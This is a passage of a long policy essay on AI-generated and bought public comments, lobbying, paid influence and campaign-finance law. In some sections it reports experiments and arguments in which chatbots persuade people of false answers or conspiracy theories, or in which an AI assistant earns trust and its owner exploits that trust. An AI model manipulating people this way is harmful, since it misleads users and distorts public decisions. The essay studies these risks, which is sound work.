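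The fakes were easy to detect because they repeated the same texts. Only 6% of all comments were unique, and seven texts accounted for 38%, or about 8.2 million comments. Other automated campaigns of the time were just as clumsy. In June 2018, a bot sent the US Food and Drug Administration 255,000 comments against flavoured vapes in four days before technical staff isolated the four internet addresses it was using, according to the Washington Examiner's *FDA hit with bot-generated wave of fake comments on flavored vapor products*.

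Repeated text can reveal a campaign even when the senders are real people. SEATCA, an alliance of tobacco control groups in South-East Asia, describes a study of an Australian consultation on vaping. More than a quarter of the submissions from individual e-cigarette users contained text from an industry campaign. These users may have agreed with the text, but officials could tell that someone else had written it.

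### What language models add

Language models let a buyer of mass comments make each one different. They don't make the comments cheaper to write, because copying a comment already costs nothing. If officials count each distinct text once, 8.2 million copies of seven texts count as seven comments. At a tenth of a cent each, a model could write 8.2 million different comments for about $8,200. The buyer would still have to find names and addresses and submit the comments without arousing suspicion.

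Models can also supply personal details, such as a job, a child with asthma or a broken boiler. Such details used to be good evidence of a real author because inventing them took some thought. *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* reports an experiment in which people rated a model's imitations of contributions to the BBC programme *Question Time* as more authentic than the real ones.

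Kreps and Kriner tested whether officials could tell the difference in 2020, two years before ChatGPT.

1. Students wrote left-leaning and right-leaning letters on six issues: gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes.
2. The researchers gave these letters to GPT-3 as examples and had it write new ones.
3. They emailed 32,398 letters, some by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators.
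4. They compared how often the legislators replied, on the reasoning that a busy office wouldn't answer a message that was obviously robotic.

The two response rates differed by only 2% overall. They were almost identical on gun control and health care. GPT-3 did slightly better on education, though the difference could be due to chance. On the other three issues, legislators answered GPT-3's letters about 4% less often. Some of its letters contained mistakes that showed a machine had written them, such as one from a "Rebecca Johnson" who described herself as a single father. Current models would rarely make that mistake.

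The students' letters didn't come from constituents either, so the experiment shows that even GPT-3 could replace a hired letter writer, but not that legislators treat invented letters as well as genuine ones. Replying also takes an office little effort, and a reply doesn't tell us whether the letter affected a legislator's vote.

Officials could use software to detect AI-written text, and Kreps and Kriner mention accuracy of close to 90%. If an agency received 10,000 comments, of which a model wrote 1,000, a detector that is right 90% of the time would flag 900 of those. It would also flag 900 of the 9,000 that people wrote themselves, so half of the flagged comments would be human-written. An AI-written comment can also express a real person's view. If an agency threw out a letter from Sean Boyle, the data centre opponent who cleans up his drafts with AI, it would be ignoring a real objector.

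### The South Coast vote

The best-known recent case is from the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025, after nearly two years of preparation, its board voted on two rules for gas furnaces and water heaters. The rules set targets for electric heat pumps to rise from 30% of heater sales in 2027 to 90% in 2036. Manufacturers would also have paid a fee on each gas appliance, starting at $50 for a water heater and $100 for a furnace. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths and more than 10,000 new cases of asthma.

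A California air board that usually receives only a handful of comments on an agenda item received more than 20,000 opposing proposed rules, and it rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5. The Los Angeles Times obtained public records showing that the comments came through CiviClick, a company that calls itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Its investigation appears in Government Technology under the headline *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which overstates the evidence that AI generated the comments and that they swayed the decision.

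Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is a partner at California Strategies, a large lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company. The gas company opposed the rules, but nobody has established that it or Sempra paid for the emails. Klink did not answer questions about who paid or how much. At the FCC campaign's rate, 20,000 comments would cost a little under $10,000, though a service that contacts real people probably charges more.

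CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told Campaigns & Elections that the firm contacted more than half a million real people in the region from its database of advocates. If so, at most about 4% of them sent a message, which is a believable rate for people chosen because they were likely to agree. Klink argues that the district had explained the costs of its rules badly, and that CiviClick informed residents and made it easy for them to object. On this account, the campaign did what unions and environmental groups do when they ask members to send a form letter.

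Some of the emails don't fit that account. One thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted. Several came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names. Staff wrote to 172 of the supposed senders to check. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that only five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a letter, and three knew nothing about it.

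Three denials are enough to justify an investigation, which environmental groups have asked state and local prosecutors to open. But they don't show how common the problem was, because anywhere from 3 to 170 of the 172 letters could be false. Even if the five people were a random sample of all the senders, the false share could plausibly be as low as 15% or as high as 95%. They may well not be a random sample, since someone who has never heard of a letter may be more likely to answer the agency's question out of alarm, or more likely to delete it as spam.

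It is also unclear whether the campaign used AI, although many people cite it as an example of AI astroturfing (presenting an organised, paid campaign as spontaneous public support). Clevinger denies using AI in this campaign, though he confirms that CiviClick offers clients AI tools to personalise their messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, doesn't believe him.

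It is unclear whether the emails decided the vote. Klink said that CiviClick "made the ultimate difference", but in a sponsored article that advertised the service. People inside the agency, who had nothing to sell, are a better source, and they told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. But the board was also under a lot of other pressure. Klink counts almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups among the opponents. Bill Essayli, the US Attorney for the area, had warned that he would challenge in court any ban or penalty on gas appliances. About 250 people joined the meeting, and many of the rules' opponents there worried about the cost of new equipment.

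If one of the seven members who voted against the rules had switched, the vote would have been a tie, so the emails blocked a majority only if they changed at least two of the votes cast. Nobody has shown that they did. There is good evidence that officials took notice of the emails, but not of what the board would have done without them.

### Eighty-five letters in the Bay Area

Far fewer emails reached the Bay Area Air District, which was preparing to enforce a rule that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes around San Francisco. The writers worried about the cost to homeowners and asked for more study of the economic effects. In spring 2026 the district's staff recommended delaying the rule for a year. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that at least 85 of the emails came from a software company that uses AI. The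 Bay Area Council, an advocacy group whose members include large businesses, had paid the company.

Chevron, which belongs to the council and owns a refinery in the area, gave it about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, when the council was campaigning against the rule. The council did not answer questions about what the payment was for, and Chevron did not comment. The money could have paid for the emails, other lobbying or the council's rent, so the cost per letter can't be calculated by dividing $150,000 by 85.

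A buyer may do better with 85 letters than with 20,000. The 20,000 letters in Los Angeles made staff suspicious within weeks, but 85 could plausibly come from a few streets of worried homeowners. Small agencies are the easiest targets in this respect, because they normally hear from almost nobody and may take 85 letters seriously.

The delay followed the letters, but that doesn't prove the letters caused it. Staff may have thought the rule needed more economic analysis regardless of who asked for it. If so, they responded to the argument, which would have been as good from one honest lobbyist as from 85 residents. The deception would matter only if staff recommended the delay because they thought so many residents wanted it.

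Officials sometimes discover fakes by writing back. Takemura describes emails supporting a gas pipeline in North Carolina that came through CiviClick. When two county commissioners replied to people they took for constituents, those people had no idea what the commissioners were talking about. She also mentions emails sent to Bay Area air regulators through Speak4, another firm that advertises its use of AI. Ten of the supposed senders said they had not written them. A commissioner with a dozen emails can easily check them by replying, but an agency with 20,000 can check only a sample, and few people may answer.

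### Real people with ready-made opinions

A campaign can mislead an official without inventing senders. In 2026 the European Commission asked the public about revising its tobacco laws and received 88,000 responses in a month, when similar consultations usually get fewer than 1,000. Dutch journalists analysed more than 65,000 of them and concluded that AI had written 22,500. Almost all of those came from one tool, made by the cigarette company Philip Morris International, according to the National Committee Against Smoking's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026). The committee is a French anti-smoking group with an interest in the matter, but the numbers come from the journalists.

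The tool, called "Your Voice Your Choice", mentioned Philip Morris only in small print. Posters in tobacconists' shops and emails to customers directed people to it. Users said whether they smoked and which products they used, then chose from eleven "important aspects", ten of which were arguments against stricter rules. The tool then wrote a first-person response for them to submit. In at least 50 cases, it added arguments against regulation that the user hadn't chosen.

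The journalists found the tool attributing unwanted arguments to people in only 50 of 22,500 responses, or about one in 450. Most of the users were probably customers who did oppose stricter rules. The company misled officials mainly by hiding its role and offering people a lopsided choice of opinions. Someone reading the differently worded responses would overestimate how many people had thought the question through for themselves. It is too early to look for an effect on the law, which the Commission was still revising when the journalists published. The Commission said it was paying close attention to reports of industry campaigns.

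The Critic's *Disengaging from the stakeholders*, an opinion piece, defends the responses to an earlier EU consultation on taxing e-cigarette liquid and nicotine pouches. Most of the 18,480 responses opposed the taxes. A consultancy called Impact Unfiltered claimed that thousands of them used terms the tobacco industry had invented, such as "harm reduction" and "illicit trade". A Commission official also thought that some of the responses were probably coordinated.

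The Critic's writer replies that these are ordinary phrases, and that people naturally respond when a tax affects something they buy every week. Clearing the Air, a website about harm reduction, found each phrase in fewer than 1,500 of the responses, with very little repeated text. It counted only 133 responses sent through copy-and-paste forms. By its count, 99.9% of the 473,461 responses to a 2021 consultation on corporate governance came through such forms, which were created by large campaign groups such as Friends of the Earth.

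The comparison with campaign groups is fair. An official who discounts responses because a company organised them should also discount those a charity organised, at least when counting how many people feel strongly. But the lack of repeated text is weaker evidence of separate writers than it used to be. Before language models, 18,480 different texts would have been a good reason to believe that 18,480 people wrote them, but Philip Morris's tool has since generated thousands of different texts for one company. Better evidence for The Critic's side is that everyone who responded had to open an account with an email address and two-step verification.

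A letter-writing tool can also reverse its user's message. Rachel Antell, an archival producer, tried one offered by Neighbors for Strong Communities, a group that supports the $111 billion merger of Paramount and Warner Bros. She entered a letter asking California's Attorney General to oppose the merger, which twelve states are suing to stop. The software turned it into a letter of support and made up a life story for her, according to Techdirt's *Fake Consumer Group Using AI To Generate Fake Support For Paramount Merger* (2026). The group doesn't disclose its donors and denies that Paramount funds it directly.

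Antell's trial is clear evidence of deception, but it doesn't show how many people sent letters like hers or whether the Attorney General took any notice of them. An inattentive user might have sent the letter without reading it. She would still have been a real person with a real address, and could truthfully have told an investigator that she had used the website.

### Ninety thousand answers without any writing

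Even the largest recent British case had little to do with language models. In late 2023 the government consulted on smoking and youth vaping, including a proposal to restrict disposable vapes. The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) records 118,756 responses, of which officials attributed 90,835 to bots. Many of these were duplicates sent in rapid succession from a few internet addresses. They also didn't follow the route through the questions that the form required.

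University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) describes what Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore found in further details they obtained under freedom of information law. Almost all the bot responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes and said the respondent had heard of the consultation on social media. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), 90,833 of them answered only three questions. Including the bots would have made it appear that 81.3% of respondents opposed the restrictions, when 79.6% of the other respondents were in favour.

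None of the responses contained any written text, so a simple script that ticked boxes would have been enough to produce them, though the Guardian called the senders AI bots. The researchers couldn't identify who was behind the responses. They also couldn't independently check the government's classification, because it withheld the technical data.

The bots had no effect on the policy, since officials discarded their responses and the government went ahead with its ban. A spokesperson said that the controls had worked, but whoever ran the bots was careless. Among the 27,921 genuine respondents, supporters of restrictions outnumbered opponents by about 16,500. The same number of undetected fake responses opposing restrictions would have produced a tie, and the bots sent more than five times that many. The form also had 27 optional comment boxes, which a language model could have filled with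 different answers each time.

Researchers learn about the campaigns that officials catch, and those are likely to be the clumsier ones, so the documented cases may make bought support look less effective than it is. But a large number of responses doesn't guarantee success, even when officials accept that the senders are real. When Britain consulted on plain packaging for cigarettes, organised campaigns supplied 665,989 of the 668,433 responses. Britain eventually introduced plain packaging despite heavy opposition from the industry.

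### What officials can rely on instead

Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators who can't trust their mail should use opinion polls and hold more town meetings. A poll is hard to flood because the pollster decides whom to ask. But it gives a person who has never thought about water heaters the same weight as one who has to replace theirs next month, so it doesn't show how strongly people feel, which is what made letters useful. A meeting keeps that information but excludes people who work in the evening or live too far away.

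An agency could also make commenting harder by requiring identity checks or puzzles that are difficult for software to solve. Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos told The Guardian that every barrier to bots "also makes it harder for real people to take part". Such a barrier makes letters informative again only if it hinders those who buy letters more than it hinders citizens. Ten extra minutes might put off half of the residents who would have written about a flood risk, but would hardly affect a company that can pay people to spend that time.

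Officials may also rely more on people they already know. That would favor professional lobbyists, whose names and clients officials can usually identify, over residents who have never met a regulator.

### AI in professional lobbying

*Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (Nay, 2023) was an early attempt to automate a lobbyist's paperwork. Nay gave OpenAI models summaries of bills in Congress and companies' descriptions of their business, and asked whether each bill was relevant to the company. The newest model was right in 75.1% of 485 cases, only about 20 more than if it had always answered "not relevant" (70.9%). But the previous model, which was only slightly older, was right in just 52.2%. Both are now several generations out of date.

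When the model classified a bill as relevant, it drafted a letter to the bill's sponsor. Its first letter for Alkermes, a drug company, supported a bill that would let the government negotiate drug prices, which a drug company is unlikely to want. Nay then told the model to seek changes that would raise the company's profits and to justify them on broader grounds. The second letter still supported the bill, but asked for provisions that took account of research costs and kept prices "fair and reasonable". Nay didn't send the letters, so we don't know whether a legislator would have acted on them.

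The California cases suggest that people in the lobbying business now use such software to sell or commission letters that appear to come from the public. Klink's firm lobbies for more than 100 clients, and the founder of Influent, whose AI writes the letters about the Paramount merger, registered as a lobbyist in California in 2025. Outsiders have a harder time seeing how lobbying firms use AI for research and drafting, because disclosure rules mostly cover clients and payments. The filings that revealed Chevron's $150,000 didn't even show what the council had spent it on.

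Nay thought that cheaper lobbying might help charities and individual citizens more than companies, and MyCapitol.ai is based on the same idea. But he suspected that campaign donations matter more than anything a model can write, and other parts of lobbying are just as hard to automate. Klink described the 20,000 emails as one part of a larger effort. A residents' group could probably afford the emails, but getting 40 local governments to join would be much harder.

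## Whether bought influence is flexible

Once the air board in Los Angeles had voted on gas heaters, the 20,000 emails against its rules had no further use. Whoever paid for them could not reuse them in a dispute about water rates, but could have spent the same money on a campaign about that or any other issue. In Paul Christiano's terms, the payer had exchanged a flexible resource for an inflexible one.

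Four questions help to place other purchases between these extremes:

1. Can the buyer store it until they need it?
2. Can the buyer move it to another cause?
3. Can the buyer keep it from rivals, who might use it themselves or undo it?
4. Can the buyer hold it without spending it, so that it does its work and is still there afterwards?

| What the buyer has | Stored | Moved | Kept from rivals | Held without being spent |
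|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only as a threat |
| An advertisement | No | Until it runs | No | No |
| A changed opinion | For a while | Rarely | No | Yes, while it lasts |
| A loyal audience | With upkeep | Within limits | Only by its owner | Mostly |
| A reputation | Yes | Within limits | From use, but not from attack | Yes, if the advice seems good |

A campaign can rewrite or cancel an advertisement until the day it runs. After that, the campaign has only what viewers remember of it, and a rival can buy the next slot.

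A changed opinion lasts longer, though most of the effect of one conversation fades within months. It is hard to move to another cause. People's political views tend to go together, so someone who wants higher taxes on the rich probably also wants a higher minimum wage, but changing one view need not change the other. *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* (Coppock and Green, 2022) reports survey experiments with members of the public and political elites. The average effect on views that the messages did not target was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Coppock and Green found that changing one view need not change related views, even among people whose views were consistent to begin with. A later note, *Errata On Coppock and Green (2022)*, corrects nine misstatements but leaves this finding unchanged.

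*Evaluating Dynamic Constraint in Belief Systems* reports a similar result among 2,414 Americans who read facts about income inequality and social mobility. The facts greatly changed beliefs about those subjects but did not change peripheral beliefs. A donor who pays to change minds about a tax on sugary drinks will probably have to pay again to change minds about plastic bags.

Rivals can also undo bought influence. In the experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a chatbot that argued for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Chatbots that argued for the theory made people believe it more, but a later correction reversed the increase.

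An audience is more useful because its members come back. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026) identified more than 80 influencers on X whom a marketing firm, Urban Legend, had probably paid to share articles, most of them favourable to the AI industry. The firm pays for results such as clicks and sign-ups, and some of its campaigns have conflicted with others. A client can send the same followers to an article about chip exports one month and an article on another subject the next. But the client's rivals can also pay to reach those followers, because the influencer still controls the audience. The followers' views also limit what the influencer can promote, so one with an audience of Trump supporters can't easily campaign for a Democrat.

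A reputation for good advice comes closest to flexible influence. In the 2021 essay *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes points out that persuasion doesn't have to be permanent if the persuader becomes the source someone trusts most and that person comes back before the effect wears off. She imagines an AI assistant that is reliably right about things its user can check, so the user also believes it about things they can't. Whoever controls the assistant could decide later how to use that trust.

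Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people's trust in an adviser depends on how often it has been right. Participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a chatbot, which argued for one answer in each conversation. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had been right before persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. When nobody told them the answers, they followed the always-wrong chatbot 48% of the time and the always-right one 38% of the time.

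In the first experiment, a chatbot with a perfect record could also persuade people of a false answer, which suggests how an owner might use a reputation for accuracy to mislead people. Participants mostly trusted the chatbot from the start and stopped only when they saw it fail, so its owner wouldn't have to earn the reputation first. The questions had objectively correct answers, but most political questions don't, so a voter who takes bad advice about a tax bill may never find out, and the assistant's owner can keep using that voter's trust.

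### Flexible money and inflexible effects

If AI makes it easy to turn money into influence on any subject, money becomes more flexible, but the influence won't necessarily be flexible once somebody has bought it.

Suppose a foundation with $1 million expects an important vote next year but doesn't know which of ten subjects it will concern. If it takes a year to build an organisation that can persuade voters, the foundation has to start now. If it spends $100,000 on each subject, $900,000 will go to subjects that never come up. If it can buy persuasion within a week, it can wait and spend the whole $1 million on the subject that matters. Its budget for that subject is then ten times larger, even if each conversation costs as much as before. The gain is smaller if its rivals also wait, because they will all compete for the same voters in the same few weeks. After the vote, the foundation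 will have spent all its money and changed some voters' minds about only one subject.

The AI industry's own political spending shows the same difference. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, the committee that wants lighter regulation of AI, has received $125 million. The committee gave $20 million each to Think Big, which targets Democratic voters, and American Mission, which targets Republicans. Think Big advertised that Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, had "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

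The money could have paid for either message until somebody spent it. But neither advertisement mentioned AI, so a Utah voter who came to trust McAdams had no reason to change their mind about AI regulation.

Influence over a member of Congress is more flexible than influence over the voters who elect them, because a legislator will vote on hundreds of bills. But the legislator decides how to vote, so the donor has to rely on gratitude or fear. Fear is the main way that money can influence a candidate without being spent, since a candidate who expects a $10 million attack may change position before anyone buys an advertisement. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how AI companies' committees copied the cryptocurrency industry's strategy of building up a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who favour unwelcome regulation, and rewarding allies in both parties.

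Candidates will ignore the threat if the fund never carries it out, so the fund has to spend some of its money. Leading the Future and a rival network, Public First, spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, in a New York primary. That was 42% of what they spent on all the primaries.

### What equal budgets preserve

When money easily buys influence, groups with equal budgets can copy each other more easily, which supports the strategy-stealing assumption. Public First, which wants stricter AI regulation, started months after Leading the Future to counter it. It also has separate committees for Democratic and Republican candidates, and Koltai found that its advertisements likewise supported or criticised Trump depending on the audience. The union in the referendum example would be much harder to copy.

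But the assumption compares groups of similar size, and the right measure of size changes as money becomes more useful. Suppose influence comes partly from money and partly from trust, which here includes numbers and devotion. If money accounts for a fraction w of all influence, a group with a share m of the money and a share t of the trust has this share of the influence:

wm + (1 − w)t.

AI that makes bought persuasion cheaper raises w. The table shows what happens when w rises from 0.2 to 0.8.

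| Group | Share of money | Share of trust | Influence at w = 0.2 | Influence at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 10% | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| Donors' fund | 60% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Everyone else | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The union and the fund trade places in influence, although neither has lost money or trust and each can copy how the other spends. A group loses influence whenever its share of trust is larger than its share of money, as the group with more volunteers did when bought hours became cheaper. If every group then successfully copies the others, each keeps its share of the money, which may be quite different from its original share of influence.

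This matters for Christiano's original problem too. Suppose unaligned AI systems earn 5% of the world's money but nobody trusts them. They have 1% of all influence when w is 0.2 and 4% when w is 0.8. Even if people copied everything these systems did from then on, they would end up with 96% of all influence at the higher w, instead of 99%.

The old distribution of cultural influence may not have been entirely worth preserving. Barnes observes that American universities, newsrooms, technology companies and creative professions employ people who are more left-leaning, cosmopolitan and atheistic than the median American. This probably helps those views spread, because populist causes have fewer talented people producing material for them. If AI does this work instead, the professional class loses influence, and many voters might reasonably welcome that.

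### When some views are easier to sell

The calculation so far assumes that a dollar buys as much influence for one cause as for another. Both persuasion problems on Paul Christiano's list are reasons to doubt this.

He calls one of them "persuasion as fragility". Suppose an AI system faithfully does whatever a person called Paul wants. A rival can make the system work for something else by changing what Paul wants, without defeating the system or harming Paul. Paul's side can't use the same attack against an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, because that goal doesn't depend on what any person wants. The union is fragile in a similar way to Paul's system. If the fund can persuade the union's leaders to support its side of the referendum, it gains the union's budget and perhaps some of its volunteers.

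Paul could protect himself by talking to people only in very controlled conditions. Christiano suspects that many people would refuse to do this. They might accept physical isolation to avoid a dangerous disease, but they would lose much more by cutting themselves off from other people's ideas. Barnes worries that people who fear manipulation may let themselves and their children hear only what fits their existing beliefs, and that society could then divide into isolated groups that can't reason together or cooperate.

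The other failure mode Christiano describes is "asymmetric persuasion", in which some values are easier to persuade people to adopt than others. In his example, it might be easier to win people over to a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than to subtler values. Supporters of the simple ideology can then gain influence through persuasion in a way that supporters of subtler values can't. Christiano thinks this is more important than fragility because it matters even before AI becomes powerful.

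He credits Wei Dai with emphasising the problem. Dai argues that in a contest to manipulate others, people with simple values, or AI systems working for them, have an advantage over people with complicated values and moral doubts. Manipulating someone also seems easier than protecting them, because a manipulator can check whether the target has accepted a new view and learn from the result, while a protective AI has to tell manipulation apart from useful information.

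Suppose two causes have $1 million each and a conversation costs $4, so each can buy 250,000 conversations. If the simpler cause persuades 6 people in 100 and the subtler one persuades 2, they gain 15,000 and 5,000 supporters. The subtler cause would need $3 million to gain as many as the simpler one. If the price falls to 40 cents, the gains become 150,000 and 50,000. The ratio is still three to one, but the gap has grown from 10,000 people to 100,000. The larger gap could decide an election that the smaller one would not.

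A large majority is fairly safe from a single round of spending on persuasion. If a rival has 1% of the money and persuades three times as well per dollar, it gets about 3% of the influence. The danger is greater if the people it persuades also give it their money. If the ratio of its resources to everyone else's started at 1:99 and doubled every few years, it would reach 128:99 after seven doublings, and the rival would hold 56% of all resources. This assumes that converts hand over their resources and that later converts are as easy to persuade as the first, which is unlikely for most causes. It is more plausible for a movement that tells its members to donate and recruit, and Barnes expects persuasive AI to favour such ideologies.

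Christiano has mixed feelings about this failure mode because he is happy for people to change their minds through the kinds of argument he endorses. He would feel differently if a brute-force search found an argument that could make people want a more complex universe. It would also be good if true claims were easier to argue for than false ones, but the evidence for this is mixed. In the conspiracy experiments, neither side had a consistent advantage on average, though arguing against a theory produced more of the large changes. Arguing against a theory also had a large effect on participants' practice social media posts, while arguing for it had little. Jones and colleagues found that true answers were easier to defend only when people had already been very confident in their own answer. None of these experiments compared simple values with subtle ones, so the size of Christiano's asymmetry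 is still unknown.

He adds that a majority doesn't have to rely on copying, because it can stop a minority from doing something harmful. But to stop a persuasive minority, it has to act while it is still a majority.

### Whether discovery destroys bought legitimacy

Legitimacy might resist purchase altogether, because a buyer can have the appearance of real support only until somebody finds the payment.

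In one recent example, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition asked child safety groups to endorse its proposals, which resembled a California measure that OpenAI supported. OpenAI's name was missing from the coalition's appeals and website, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, although the San Francisco Standard described the coalition as "entirely funded" by the company. OpenAI had reportedly pledged $10 million to promote the measure. Wilkins reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* that at least two groups withdrew their support after learning of OpenAI's role. Josh Golin, who runs the non-profit FairPlay for Kids, found out before joining and declined.

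OpenAI's link to the measure was public. Common Sense Media (2026), which wrote the measure, had announced in January that OpenAI supported it. The announcement was about the measure, not the coalition, but anyone who looked up the measure could have seen the company's name. If child safety professionals missed the connection, most voters would too.

The argument fails when the payment stays hidden for long enough. The influencer campaigns that Model Republic uncovered had run for more than a year, and most of the posts gave no sign that anyone had paid for them. The reporter identified the posts by a tracking address in their links that an ordinary reader would not notice. Even then, he could only say that the influencers had probably been paid, and Urban Legend declined to comment.

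Discovery can also come too late to affect the decision. New York's Attorney General reported on the fake net neutrality comments in 2021, more than three years after the government voted to repeal the rules. A buyer who needs legitimacy only until a vote loses little from being exposed afterwards. The influencer or front group may also lose more trust than the buyer, who can hire another one.

Legitimacy is also easier to buy if people stop caring who pays, which could happen simply because they expect everyone to be paid. Suppose a legislator gives full weight to a group's support if it is sincere and none if somebody bought it. If the legislator thinks a fraction f of such groups are paid, and can't tell whether a particular group is, its support gets a weight of 1 − f, which falls to zero if the group is exposed as paid.

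- When f is 10%, exposure costs a paid group 90% of full weight.
- When f is 80%, exposure costs it only 20%, because it had little credibility to lose.

Sincere groups also fall from 90% to 20%, as genuine letters lose value alongside bought ones.

OpenAI has accused its critics of being paid by its competitors. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that the company has subpoenaed small advocacy groups that criticised its move towards a for-profit structure. Its attorney Ann O'Leary says it wants to know whether their funders hold stakes in competing companies. A member of one group replied that its people "actually care about this". O'Leary's question is fair, and in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* OpenAI also asks advocacy groups to be honest about whom they represent. But after the child safety coalition, a reader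 may conclude that everybody hides their funding, and a small, sincere group can't easily prove that it doesn't.

Exposure does less harm to a buyer who only wants to change opinions, because people who know a source is biased may still believe some of its claims. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a short warning that a chatbot was biased against the participant's party reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%, so most of the effect remained. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people who trusted language models more were not persuaded more by them.

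Voters in 2026 still cared about the AI industry's money. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers told him that the committees had realised how unpopular AI had become. Fear of a backlash may explain why they preferred safe seats, but another possible reason is that candidates who are sure to win can still be grateful for the support.

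The committees also left AI out of their advertisements, which was a simpler way to avoid suspicion. They disclosed the payments in federal filings, but a viewer who saw an ad praising a "MAGA warrior" had little reason to look up who paid for it. A candidate elected with that help can vote for lighter regulation, but can't truthfully say voters asked for it.

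## Whether rules can keep influence from being bought

Nobody designed most of the obstacles that have made influence hard to buy, such as the shortage of good writers. If AI removes them, legislators could create deliberate ones. They have already banned the sale of votes, which is one of Walzer's "blocked exchanges", or trades that a society forbids. Deliberate obstacles could be fairer, since the shortage of writers held back residents' groups more than oil companies. But a rule is only worth having if it stops more bought influence than honest participation and if buyers can't easily get around it.

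### Limits on spending

The most direct rule caps what each side may spend. In the referendum example, the union's lead over the donors' fund fell from 100% to 18% when the price of a conversation dropped from $20 to $3.68. A cap of $184,000 on each side would restore the full lead, because it would buy only 50,000 conversations, as many as the union's volunteers hold. At 20 cents a conversation, the cap would have to be $10,000. A cap therefore has to fall as persuasion gets cheaper, whereas legislators usually raise caps to match inflation.

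Britain caps election spending, but the U.S. Constitution restricts such caps. In the 1970s Congress limited independent spending for or against a federal candidate to $1,000 a year. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down this limit in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), along with caps on candidates' own money and on total campaign spending. It kept the limits on donations to candidates, because a large donation can be made in exchange for political favors. The justices considered independent spending less dangerous and thought it might even harm the candidate it was meant to help. They called the idea of restricting some people's speech to strengthen other people's "wholly foreign to the First Amendment".

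The justices also had practical objections. Equal caps could handicap an unknown candidate, who has to spend more to become known. They also reasoned that as long as donations are limited, a candidate's money will normally reflect the size and intensity of their support, just as the number of volunteers does. That reasoning fits a campaign with 10,000 small donors, but not an independent committee such as the AI industry's Leading the Future.

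The U.S. Supreme Court's *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) gave corporations the same freedom to spend independently. The majority thought it irrelevant that a company's money may have little to do with public support for its views, and argued that a ban on such spending would also let Congress silence newspapers. Outside groups spent more than $4 billion on the 2024 federal elections, almost 12 times as much as in 2008, according to figures from the watchdog OpenSecrets cited in Hawaii Public Radio's *Gov. Green signs law that targets corporate influence in politics* (2026).

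Later rulings went further. The Court struck down an Arizona scheme that gave extra public money to candidates with less in 2011, and overall limits on one person's donations in 2014, according to OPB's *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending* (2026). In June 2026 it also removed the limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their candidates. The Federal Election Commission's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) explains that the Court now allows restrictions on campaign money only to prevent donors from exchanging it for official acts, or appearing to. Limits on individuals' donations survive, and outside groups still may not coordinate with candidates, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) points out.

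Under this reasoning, a donor whose chatbots persuade a million voters has corrupted nobody, since no official promised anything in return. Congress can't justify restricting the donor's spending on the grounds that it gives one person too much power over public opinion, even though Walzer, Benn and Lazar object to that power. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) repeated Buckley's premise that limiting money limits speech because almost every way of communicating ideas costs money. A defender of caps might reply that the facts have changed, since a capped campaign could send as many messages as an uncapped one used to if AI makes them a hundred times cheaper. But the cap would still prevent the campaign from sending more, and the current justices would probably find that decisive.

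Several states are testing the limits of these rulings. In 2024, Maine voters approved a $5,000 annual cap on donations to committees for independent spending on state and local candidates. A federal judge permanently blocked it in July 2025, and by December the case was before an appeals court, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Dinner Table Action v. Schneider* (2025).

Hawaii and Montana have tried a different approach. States create corporations and decide what powers they have, so a state could stop giving them the power to spend on politics. Bloomberg Government's *Dark Money Critics Wield Corporate Law Against Citizens United* (2026) found supporters promoting the idea in 23 states. Hawaii passed the first such law in May 2026, although its attorney general had warned that it was likely unconstitutional, and a local think tank sued in June. On November 3, Montana's voters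 approved a similar initiative with 65% of the vote, according to Winger's *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative* (2026). The Free Speech Center's *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge* (2026) reports that the state Republican Party and several non-profits sued 18 minutes before the Associated Press called the result.

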